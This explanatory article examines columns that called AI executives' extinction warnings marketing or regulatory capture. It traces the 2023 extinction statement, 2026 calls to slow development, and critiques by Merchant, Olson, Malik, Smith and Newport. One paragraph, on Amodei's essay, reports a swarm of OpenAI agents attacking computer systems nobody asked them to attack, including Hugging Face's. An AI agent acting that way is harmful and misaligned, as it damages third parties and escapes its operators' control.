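# Columns that called AI executives' extinction warnings marketing and regulatory capture

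## The warnings and the charge against them

Since 2023, the heads of several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence have publicly warned that it could one day wipe out humanity. The best known are Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; and Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Here, "extinction warning" means any public statement that advanced AI could kill all or most people or permanently end human control.

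Starting in March 2023, columnists at the Los Angeles Times, Bloomberg Opinion, the Observer and other outlets argued that such warnings are good for business because they make the product sound powerful and invite rules that only established companies can meet. The dispute was still going on in the autumn of 2026, when Amodei and Altman asked for a slowdown in AI development ten weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

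### The statement of May 2023

The first big public appeal of 2023 was an open letter published in March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with backing from Elon Musk. It asked AI developers to stop training their largest models for six months. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed, but few of them worked at the leading AI companies, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* for the New York Times. Altman did not sign, complaining that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause." Meyer (2023) recalled the remark in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, a Fortune newsletter, when Altman signed a much shorter open letter two months later.

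Early in May, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden and Vice President Harris to discuss regulation. On 16 May, Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee, saying, "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." He named no particular harm in that sentence, but the statement he signed two weeks later warned of extinction. He also asked the senators for government intervention and favored licensing the makers of the largest models.

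On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories called for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed three company heads first, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Other executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also signed, but the release pointed out that nobody from Meta's leadership did. The two most influential academics to sign were Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who had quit Google that same month, he said, to speak more freely, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. Both had won the Turing Award, computing's highest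 honor, for their work on neural networks, the technique underlying today's AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them and ran AI research at Meta at the time, did not sign. Other academic signatories included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook with Russell, and Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and a former president of Estonia also signed.

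The line between company and university researchers was not always clear. The list of signatories to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* describes David Silver as a professor with posts at both Google DeepMind and University College London, and Ian Goodfellow, who wrote a standard textbook with Bengio, as a Google DeepMind scientist. This matters to anyone who wants the views of people without a stake. Strictly, an outside researcher is one who does not work for a company that builds frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day. Hinton met that definition in May 2023, but he had only recently left Google.

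The companies did not initiate the statement either. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that it was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. It went first to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton, and then to the companies, where some employees signed it. Hendrycks kept it short because a long list of proposed measures would have divided people who agreed on the danger, so the signatories did not ask for a law, a license or a pause. In the accompanying press release, the Center also wrote that society must address the harms AI was already doing, but the 22-word statement did not mention them.

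### September to November 2026

The warnings returned three years later. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on getting AI systems to do what people intend (alignment science), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for the hardest version of the problem.

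Coxon's post had drawn more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to Forlini's (2026) Fortune commentary, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. Forlini gave Coxon credit for surrendering his Anthropic shares but complained, with some reason, that he had offered no documents or specific incident. The journalist Taylor Lorenz was harsher and accused him of "vagueposting".

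On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), an essay calling on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a catastrophe short of extinction, though he also listed loss of control over AI systems among the risks.

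Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace. Third, governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. Amodei wrote that he had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to learn much from. He also noted that Anthropic's support for regulation had already drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

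Altman agreed the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, and he promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) covers this subject and the question of whether competition law lets rivals coordinate at all. Musk, whose data centers have Anthropic as a large customer, also endorsed the essay. Within hours, Amodei faced the accusation he had expected. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for an end to open-source AI (models that anyone may download and run) and for putting "enormous technological and economic power" in Anthropic's hands. Within days, the Associated Press listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and President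 Trump as obstacles to any slowdown, in a report that ABC News ran as *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Trump responded on 29 September, when six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The vice president presented it as evidence that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Amodei signed and told reporters that it was only "a start".

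Anthropic's draft prospectus leaked in the same week. In it, the company told prospective investors of a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would put off its own share sale until it could make safety decisions with confidence, but Basu noted that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in the meantime. In November, Amodei set out principles for AI legislation in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic went public on 19 November.

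### The columnists and their three charges

Four writers recur in the argument. Brian Merchant was the technology columnist of the Los Angeles Times in 2023 and wrote a history of the Luddites. Parmy Olson covers technology for Bloomberg Opinion and later wrote a book about the rivalry between OpenAI and DeepMind. John Naughton, an emeritus professor at the Open University, has long written a technology column for the Observer, a British Sunday paper. Its columns from 2023 and 2024 are on the website of the Guardian, then its sister paper. Kenan Malik, also of the Observer, writes mostly about politics and ideas and came to AI from those subjects.

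A column is signed opinion, for which the writer rather than the paper is responsible. Fortune prints a notice under its commentary pieces that the opinions are "solely the views of their authors", and most papers follow the same rule whether or not they print it. Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), a news report on the Center's statement published on 30 May 2023, presented Merchant's view as that of one Times columnist, so it would be wrong to write that "the Los Angeles Times called the warnings marketing". Syndicated columns can also run in papers that had no part in producing them. HeraldNet's *We should worry more about AI’s creators than AI itself*, which calls vague talk of world-destroying AI "a masterful marketing ploy", is a reprint on the site of a daily in Washington State.

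What the columnists and their allies allege comes to three separate things.

The marketing charge is that extinction warnings make a company's AI look powerful, which helps sell it or attract investors. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* summarized the charge as "The paranoia is the marketing" and quoted Merchant in support.

The capture charge is that the warnings help bring about rules that favor the companies issuing them. Economists use the term regulatory capture when an industry shapes its own regulation for its own benefit. The firms that gain are usually established companies, which can pay for lawyers and safety audits that newcomers can't afford. Palihapitiya's complaint about Amodei is an example of this charge.

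One charge is that the warnings distract from harms AI already causes. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted a post in which Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster so that nobody would look at data theft, wasted energy and bias.

Critics often make the charges of marketing, distraction and regulatory capture together, but one can hold without the others, as the May 2023 statement shows. Meyer made the first two charges, writing that the statement "bigs up the perceived power of the technology" and steers attention to the long term, away from propaganda and bias. But Meyer also observed that the signatories had avoided any concrete measure that might tie their hands later. This weakens the capture charge, because a statement that asks for no rule is a poor way to get a favorable one.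 A defender of that charge would reply that the statement made legislators more receptive to requests made elsewhere, and Altman had testified in the Senate two weeks before. An opinion writer in Undark likewise offered distraction and marketing as separate motives, either of which would be sufficient on its own.

The charges partly conflict. The distraction charge holds that the warnings keep legislators from regulating today's products, while the capture charge holds that they help get new rules passed. One speech can do both only if the new rules apply to imagined future systems or mainly to competitors. The marketing and capture charges also fit together poorly, because calling a model dangerously clever may attract customers but may also lead a regulator to forbid its sale. On the day of Amodei's essay, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law with the power to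 block unsafe models. Such a law could block Anthropic's own models. The capture charge depends on whether it would burden Anthropic less than its competitors, which the warning alone cannot show.

### Three questions

Behind all three charges lie three questions. Does the warning benefit the company? Does the speaker believe it? Is it true?

Suppose the owner of a firm that sells flood barriers warns a riverside town that the river will flood this winter. The warning brings in orders, but the owner has a private forecast of a dry season and doesn't believe what he is saying. In January the river floods anyway. The warning was profitable, insincere and true, and none of these facts alone would have let the townspeople work out the other two. If a different owner sincerely feared a flood and gave the barriers away at a loss, but had misread the gauge, the warning would be unprofitable, sincere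 and false.

Critics of the AI companies do sometimes separate whether a warning is self-serving from whether it is sincere or true. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing manifestos by technology executives, responded to Amodei's essay five days after it appeared with *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He pointed out that Amodei was asking everyone to slow down while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He was willing to grant for the sake of argument that the concern was genuine, but he objected to letting Amodei's industry police itself. Meyer explained why the 2023 statement suited its signatories, but allowed that the extinction risk might exist, "though I remain skeptical". Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent needs the same care. It is good evidence of what Hubinger believes, but it is one person's estimate, and as evidence about the risk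 itself it is only as good as the reasons behind it.

### Criti-hype

The term "criti-hype" also turns up often in this debate. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined it in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, to describe criticism that repeats inflated claims about a technology's power, and so spreads them. His targets were mostly academics, journalists and filmmakers who took a company's boast, such as that it could steer the behavior of millions, and presented it as a danger without checking whether it was true. This gives the critic an alarming subject and the company free publicity.

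The idea fits AI easily, though not perfectly. By 2023 it was common to say that hype and panic were the same thing, as in the title of New Lines Magazine's *AI hype and panic are two sides of the same coin*. But Vinsel was writing about critics who unintentionally advertised for a company, whereas in 2023 the sellers were giving the warnings themselves, so the marketing charge adds an intention that criti-hype does not need. Calling a warning criti-hype also answers the third question, because the term applies only if the claim about the technology's power is inflated. Anyone who applies it to an extinction warning has already decided that the danger is exaggerated, and still needs to give an argument for that.

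## The argument from motive

Two columns published about ten weeks apart in 2023, one by Brian Merchant and one by Parmy Olson, gave the marketing charge its familiar form. Both writers describe what AI companies stand to gain from frightening talk and infer from that why executives talk that way. Much of what they describe is on the public record, but their conclusion is not, and most of the problems with the charge are in that inference.

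### Merchant's question

Merchant made this argument first, in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* on 31 March 2023, two months before the extinction statement. The Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause was in the news that week, and most of the remarks Merchant tried to explain were milder than what came later. Altman had said he was "a little bit scared" of the technology. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had said that it would at some point be easy to do a great deal of harm with such models. The company had also published a paper on how many jobs its models would affect.

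Why, Merchant asked, would a chief executive keep going on stage to say how worried he was about his own product? Because it is good marketing, he answered. Taken apart, the argument runs like this:

1. OpenAI makes money if people believe its models are immensely powerful.
2. Frightening talk from its executives encourages that belief.
3. The fright doesn't drive customers away, because power is what they are paying for.
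4. The public takes the talk at face value because OpenAI began as a research charity.
5. So the executives talk this way in order to sell.

Merchant argued that the warnings attract two kinds of customer. Ordinary users hear that a chatbot might unravel the world and want to try it. He didn't expect much money from them, and called the business case for monthly subscriptions unproven. He expected most of the income to come from partnerships like OpenAI's $10 billion deal with Microsoft and from contracts with large companies. Those companies, he argued, buy automation because they fear a competitor will have it first.

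For this he relied on David Noble, a historian who studied how American factories automated. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011; first published in 1984) tells the story of numerical control, in which coded instructions on tape guide a machine tool in place of a machinist's hands. The book does show the fear Merchant describes. Managers worried about falling behind, and the sellers played on it. One trade-journal editor reminded readers that whatever the new tools did for them, they would do "just as well for your competition". A man from a toolmaking firm urged them to "get in fast".

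But Noble counted fear of rivals as one motive among several, along with fascination with automation, distrust of workers and a wish for more managerial control. The Air Force also paid for nearly all the research and development, subsidized the contractors who adopted the machines, and made them a condition of defense work. Fear of rivals had little effect where that money didn't reach. In 1971, 95 percent of smaller metalworking firms owned no numerically controlled tools. A federal program that lent small firms up to 85 percent of the price made only 66 loans in three years. Noble wrote that the revolution "never quite 'took off'". Merchant was citing Noble's studies in general and had the 1970s and 1980s in mind, so he may have been thinking of the later rush to computerize. But numerical control is a weak precedent for the idea that fear of missing out is enough to sell a machine.

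The toolmakers appealed to a different fear. They frightened buyers with the competition and promised them large savings, but nobody suggested that the lathe might kill them. A manager can fear being overtaken by a rival with better software without thinking about extinction, and Merchant's best evidence for this kind of selling is the paper on jobs. In it, OpenAI and researchers from the University of Pennsylvania estimated that language models could affect at least half the tasks in about 19 percent of jobs. Dan Greene, who teaches information studies at the University of Maryland, objected that OpenAI was using "the new tool to tell its own fortune". An employer who read that paper might well start thinking about payroll savings. But a warning that software could end the world would help sell it to the same employer only if the employer inferred from the danger that the software was useful,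 and Merchant mostly took that inference for granted.

Merchant's account of OpenAI's image is better supported. The company started in 2015 as a nonprofit, with a large grant from Musk, and promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it became a capped-profit company. Merchant argued that the early years left it with a "halo of respectability", so journalists and academics went easy on it. The corporate history is a matter of record, and the halo is a reasonable guess, which he supports with the dutiful press coverage of the jobs paper. He left open whether OpenAI had meant to turn commercial all along, since the result was the same either way. That is fair as a remark about results, but he ended by telling readers that the AI companies "very much want you to be" afraid, which is a claim about intentions.

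Altman's "little bit scared" remark fits Merchant's argument poorly. It helps Merchant that Altman made it in an interview about the launch of GPT-4, since the fear came along with a new product. But according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023), Altman was worried about disinformation, cyberattacks and jobs disappearing too fast for people to adapt. He rejected the fear of AI that makes its own decisions and plots to take over, saying "This is a tool that is very much in human control." That is closer to a denial of extinction risk than a warning about it. He said "people should be happy that we are a little bit scared", and added that other developers would not put the same safety limits on their models. He was presenting OpenAI as the careful firm. That may also be a sales pitch, but it promotes the company's caution rather than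 the "fearsome power" Merchant was writing about.

Merchant could have found stronger remarks. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Techdirt piece that quoted him, collected several, including Altman's description of the bad case as "lights out for all of us". She also borrowed a comparison from the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who had argued that alarm over disinformation on Facebook helped the company, because advertisers would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. Weiss-Blatt applied this argument to OpenAI, with future employees and investors as the audience. This improves on Merchant's corporate buyer, because investors pay for what a firm may become, while a company that wants help with its invoices has no use for a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

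### Olson's additions

The Olson column that HeraldNet reprinted came out in June 2023, days after the extinction statement, so she was writing about extinction warnings specifically. She began with a false story that had just been in the news, about a military drone attacking its own operator. An Air Force colonel had described a thought experiment as though it were real.

She then supplied the step that Merchant had skipped. She imagined a buyer thinking that the technology might one day wipe out the human race, but "doesn't that just illustrate how powerfully it could ..." Vagueness helps, in her view, because people imagine the details for themselves and credit the software with unlimited powers. An excited executive might believably reason this way, but no actual buyer appears in the column. The reasoning is also poor, since plenty of deadly things are of no use to an insurance company.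 Her second complaint, that the warnings drew attention away from European legislation and from calls for an American investigation of OpenAI, belongs to the distraction charge.

Olson exempted the computer scientists who have long argued that AI systems need closer alignment with human values, writing, "I have no issue with these scientists." The exemption is to her credit, but it makes the rest of her argument harder to apply. If some people are sincerely worried, then voicing the worry doesn't show that someone is selling something, and one needs another way to tell the two groups apart. Having a company to promote doesn't cleanly separate them, because some founders came from the group she exempts. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (Ferriss, 2026), Mallaby, who has written a new book on DeepMind, traces the company's origin to a lecture Shane Legg gave in 2009. Legg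 predicted superintelligence by 2030 and said it would do things people could not control. The following year he founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. By Olson's standard he looks like one of the exempt scientists, yet her column names him among the founders who profited from the fear.

### DeepMind and Peter Thiel

Olson's only evidence that talk of danger brings in money is DeepMind. She wrote that Hassabis and Legg were open about the existential threat when they approached investors such as PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, and that they "got the money they needed".

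They did get the money. Thiel's firm put in about $2.25 million and was the first major investor, according to a New York Times report carried by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023). (Mallaby, in the Ferriss interview, says it was $2 million for half the company.) The Times report also favors Olson in one detail, which is that Hassabis was introduced to Thiel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and a leading figure in a community preoccupied with the dangers of AI. Everyone at the meeting probably already knew about the risk.

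Whether it persuaded Thiel to invest is unclear. Hassabis said he had prepared for a year and decided to talk about chess, which he knew Thiel loved. According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), he went to a party at Thiel's house and talked about how the bishop and the knight have equal value but quite different strengths, and Thiel agreed to see the founders the next day. Mallaby gives much of the credit to Luke Nosek, a partner in Thiel's firm, who was looking for the next Elon Musk and refused to give up on the deal. Thiel told Mallaby that he saw Hassabis as a missionary with one company in him. A *Book review* of Mallaby's biography on the forum LessWrong adds that Thiel liked the investment partly because it was contrarian, and that by late 2012 he had lost interest, thinking it too expensive and too mainstream.

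As the sums grew, other partners in Thiel's firm began asking whether there would ever be a product. The firm backed out of leading a later round at the last minute, though it did put in some money. If danger had been the selling point, one would expect the firm to have stayed keen. Olson's evidence is a conversation about risk followed by an investment, and the people involved give other reasons for the investment.

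Musk would have been a better example for her. According to *The Control Key*, an account of how Musk became involved in AI, Hassabis visited his rocket factory in 2012. Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if civilization collapsed. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats, since machines might surpass people and "decide to dispose of us". At the end of 2013, Musk learned that Google was about to buy DeepMind. According to *Time*, he and Nosek spent an hour on Skype with Hassabis from an upstairs closet at a Los Angeles party, trying unsuccessfully to put together the money to stop the sale.

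So fear of AI can lead a rich man to spend money. But Musk wanted to buy because he thought the danger was real and didn't trust Larry Page, Google's chief executive, to control the technology. Raising money through such warnings works on people who share the fear, and it works just as well when the warnings are sincere.

### The believer who builds

Olson also asked why these firms would build their technology if they thought there was even a tiny chance it would end civilization. She added that building it despite such a risk clashes with longtermism, a philosophy popular among AI developers, which gives great moral weight to the far future and so treats even a small risk of extinction as a priority.

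Noah Smith, an economist who writes a widely read newsletter, took up the same question three years later in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026) and suggested two answers. One is the hope of immortality. Amodei has written that AI might double the human lifespan and perhaps go on extending it. Somebody who cares about nobody else and expects to die within a few decades anyway might accept a one-in-four chance of dying sooner for a one-in-four chance of living forever. Smith thinks most founders do care about other people, and he gives more weight to the second answer, that somebody else will build AI if they don't. People at OpenAI and Anthropic look at Musk and the Chinese Communist Party and conclude that they had better get there first.

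If that is what they think, Olson's question is much weaker. She assumes that a firm removes the danger when it stops building, while the people she is criticizing assume that someone else would create the same danger. Longtermists do not have to stay out of the field either, since they can make a risk a priority and also try to be the ones who manage it. But an executive who believes none of this can say "someone worse will do it" just as easily, so how the firms behaved is better evidence of what their executives believed than the fact that the firms exist.

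### What a motive can prove

A sales motive shows that a warning would be profitable, but not that it is insincere. To show that, a critic would also need to know how a sincere executive would act. A sincere executive would have reasons to warn too, since keeping quiet about a risk of extinction to protect the share price would be seriously wrong. Lila Ibrahim, a Google DeepMind executive who signed the 2023 statement, told Fortune (2026) that the probability of extinction was "not zero" and that it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk".

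In an illustrative example with invented numbers, 100 of 200 executives believe that AI might cause extinction. Of these, 80 warn the public, out of duty or alarm. Of the other 100, 60 also do so, because it is good for business. Of the 140 who give warnings, 80 are sincere, or 57 percent. Hearing an executive's warning therefore raises the chance that he believes it only slightly, from 50 percent to 57.

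Merchant and Olson can justifiably conclude roughly this much. If warnings brought no benefit, perhaps only 10 of the 100 unbelievers would issue one, and 89 percent of warnings would be sincere. Showing that warnings bring a benefit is a good reason to lower that estimate to 57 percent. The estimate should fall below 50 percent, where the listener started, only if unbelievers warn more often than believers do. The table gives the result under several assumptions.

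| Executives who believe in the danger | Believers who warn | Unbelievers who warn | Warnings that are sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| 20% | 80% | 60% | 25% |

Olson's question about building belongs in the bottom row. If people who believe in the danger mostly refuse to run AI companies, few executives will be believers, perhaps one in five. If 60 percent of the others still warn because it is good for business, most warnings will be insincere. One can argue just as easily that many executives are believers. In 2010, as Mallaby recalls, AI could not recognize a photograph of a cat, and a person had to have extraordinary expectations of it to start a company like DeepMind. Such expectations also make people afraid. Most of the disagreement is about the starting share of believers among executives,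 which a list of the benefits of fear doesn't establish.

Dividing people into sincere and insincere is crude. An executive may believe every word and still choose the week of a product launch to say it. He may also have come to believe it because it flattered him to think he was handling something so important. The percentages in the table also don't measure the probability that AI will kill anyone, since all 200 executives could be sincere and wrong.

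One way to test the argument from motive is to look at people who had the same motive and said something else. Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses. If dread sells software to corporations, he had as much reason as Altman to spread it. But Mollman (2023) reported in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use of our time’* that Gomez had dismissed the whole subject in June 2023 as a distraction from real problems with the technology. A critic might reply that Cohere's customers want reassurance, so dismissing the danger was his way of selling. That may be true, but if commercial interest explains the warning and the dismissal equally well, it can't help anyone decide which of the two men to believe.

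### The cursed microwave

The best-known reply to the marketing charge, from Smith's newsletter, is that such warnings would be terrible marketing. Smith imagined a door-to-door salesman for the Cursed Microwave company, whose oven cooks perfectly but also paralyzes the whole family so that they can never work again. The salesman adds that the government will probably put them on welfare, and that there is a 2 to 25 percent chance the oven will destroy the human race. Smith says he would show the man out and call the FBI. The percentages match figures AI executives have given. Altman once put the chance of extinction at about 2 percent, and Amodei has several times put the chance of things going very badly at 25 percent.

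People who quote the headline tend to miss that Smith thought extinction was the "less insane part" of the pitch. He thinks the AI companies' fears are sincere, and he compared their warnings to those of scientists who worked on nuclear technology and recombinant DNA, who raised alarms about their own work and pushed for rules. He called the other half of the pitch, the promise that AI will leave people with no economic value, "a huge own goal."

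Smith and Merchant disagree here largely because Smith pictured the customer as a householder and Merchant pictured a manager who has to pay wages. A machine that does the staff's work is unwelcome to the staff but attractive to their employer, so talk about jobs can be bad publicity and still help sell the product. Extinction is different because it would kill the manager too. Smith's joke seriously weakens Merchant's idea that a threat to the world makes ordinary people eager to try a chatbot. It is less effective against Weiss-Blatt's argument about investors, who may accept a small chance of catastrophe if they think the company would otherwise become the largest in history.

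Smith also allowed that a warning could help sell a product. He wrote that the companies' actual message is closer to "Our version of our product is less likely to kill you", together with a call for regulation, and he expected the public to respond fairly well to it. Altman's "little bit scared" remark was a pitch of this kind. Smith advised the companies to talk about terrorists making viruses instead of a murderous superintelligence, because most people won't believe in one until it arrives. If he is right, the extinction warning can't have been much of an advertisement, since few people would have believed in the power it was supposed to advertise.

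To prove the charge, Merchant and Olson would need to show that buyers or investors paid because of the extinction warnings themselves, when the same companies were also demonstrating their models and predicting the end of office work. They would also need to show that executives expected this effect and spoke in order to produce it. The evidence would most likely be internal, such as a marketing plan or private messages from an executive who sounded alarmed on stage but unworried in the messages. Neither column presents such evidence.

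Smith's argument also has gaps. His salesman is a thought experiment, and we would need sales figures and surveys to know whether the warnings put real customers off or led them to buy. Even if the warnings did put customers off, that would not show they were honest, because companies often run bad advertisements. Stronger evidence of sincerity would be an executive who kept giving the warnings after seeing that they were losing him customers, recruits or political allies.

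## What the companies did with their models

In March 2024 OpenAI (2024) published a few of its founders' old private emails. It was responding to a lawsuit by Musk, one of the founders, who accused the company and Altman of breaking an agreement to develop AI openly and without chasing profit. Five days later Kenan Malik (2024), in *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology*, used the emails to argue that fear of AI had become an excuse for secrecy. The Observer ran the column on 10 March under a headline that accused "tech giants" of "inciting existential fears to evade scrutiny".

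### Malik and the Egbert manoeuvre

Malik began with H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which imagined atomic weapons thirty years before the Manhattan Project, some small enough to carry in a handbag. Countries use them in a world war, and peace comes only when an unelected world government takes charge. King Egbert of England remarks that the governed "will show their consent by silence." Malik attributes this to the politics of the time. Wells thought the common man a fool in public affairs, and the social reformer Beatrice Webb wondered whether it was safe to let the masses vote.

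Malik finds the same distrust of ordinary people in the talk about AI. He uses the term "Egbert manoeuvre" for the claim that a technology is so dangerous that a select few must control it, out of reach of democratic pressure. His example is OpenAI. In 2015 the journalist Steven Levy asked Musk and Altman whether sharing AI with everyone would help a villain like Dr Evil, and Altman answered that the villain would do better if only a few people controlled the technology. In Malik's telling, OpenAI then became one of those few, turning commercial and hiding the inner workings of ChatGPT when it launched in 2022. Sutskever defended the secrecy by saying that openness would let malicious people do a great deal of harm.

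Malik wrote that the emails show the founders never meant to stay open. Sutskever had told Musk that as AI advanced it would make sense to "start being less open", and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". Malik concluded that the lawsuit was a power struggle within Silicon Valley and had little to do with accountability. He also thought the danger was imaginary. He wrote that models like ChatGPT and Claude 3 had "negligible understanding of the real world", and that the real problems were social ones such as bias, mass surveillance and copyright theft.

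His description of the models has aged badly. Two years later, a model from the same Claude family was finding security flaws that experts had missed for decades. That doesn't show that AI could cause human extinction, but critics can no longer dismiss the danger by saying that the models only guess the next word.

The novel also fits Malik's argument in a way he may not have intended. In Wells's story the bombs are real and have already gone off, so King Egbert isn't lying about them. The trouble is that he asks nobody's permission. An executive could likewise be honest and right about a danger and still use it to take decisions away from the public. In that case Malik's complaint about democracy would still hold, but his claim that fear is a "cover" would not, because a cover has to hide some other motive.

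### The emails in full

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation, has the whole exchange. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, an unnamed correspondent wrote to Musk that giving AI away would not make it safe and might make the world more dangerous. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He argued that if there was a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves too fast for anyone to react, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI.

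Sutskever gave this reason to his colleagues years before he gave it to the public, which counts against the idea that it was a cover story, since people invent those for outsiders. OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time, and a few weeks later he told Musk that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas".

The emails do show some cynicism, but about openness. Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while, "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI cut the sentence off just before those words in the main text of its post, and Malik didn't quote them either, though they would have been useful to the column. Musk had already told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was "to attract top talent". Altman reported that the new recruits were happy to face DeepMind's counteroffers because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.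 The founders did use their public principles to hire people, but they advertised generosity.

Malik wrote that all the board members had agreed from the beginning that OpenAI could not really be open. Only Musk agrees on the page Malik quoted, but the rest of the archive mostly supports Malik's claim. In November 2015 Altman planned a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at Wired, saying that it might later be better not to share "a potentially dangerous technology" immediately. Since he meant to tell a magazine this, he does not seem to have been keeping the plan secret.

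Altman's emails are harder to interpret. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "someone other than Google" should do it first. The worry sounds sincere, but it may have been a pitch, since Altman was asking for support from a rich man known to fear AI. A month later he suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the new lab was running, because he suspected that more people would support it then. The timing shows that he was thinking about publicity, whether or not he meant the appeal.

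Will Knight (2024), in *OpenAI Was Born Amidst Fear and Drama*, a newsletter from the same week as Malik's column, took the emails as evidence of why the founders started the company, and his title describes them better than "cover" does. Malik's argument about scrutiny is stronger. Fear of bad actors is a reason to hide a model's workings from the public, but not from inspectors who have promised to keep them confidential. Amodei and Altman didn't offer outside evaluators the same access as employees until September 2026, though the risk from bad actors hadn't prevented them from doing so sooner.

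### Building what one fears

Olson had asked in 2023 why executives who feared their product would keep building it. In June 2026 Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, turned the question into a dilemma in a New York Times guest essay, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*. He was responding to an Anthropic report on recursive self-improvement, *When A.I. Builds Itself*, which many readers took for a call to pause AI worldwide. Newport pointed out that Anthropic favored slowing down only "if it were possible", and that it expected to keep going for as long as the "least cautious" developers did.

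He complained that the companies describe the harms their models will cause "while acting helpless to do anything about it", a habit he called doom trolling. He asked readers to imagine that Ford feared its F-150 trucks might burst into flames but said it could do nothing because automotive technology was too important to slow down.

If the companies believe their warnings, the only decent response is to stop at once and spend everything they have on making their rivals stop too. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. Newport calls both possibilities "monstrous".

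This argument has moral force, but it is much weaker as evidence of what the companies believe, because people often carry on with things they know to be dangerous. A reader commenting on Newport's own summary, *Dear AI Companies*, wrote that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew their business posed grave risks and kept going. The comparison is limited, because those companies hid what they knew while the AI companies publicize it, but it does show that a company can believe its work is dangerous and still continue.

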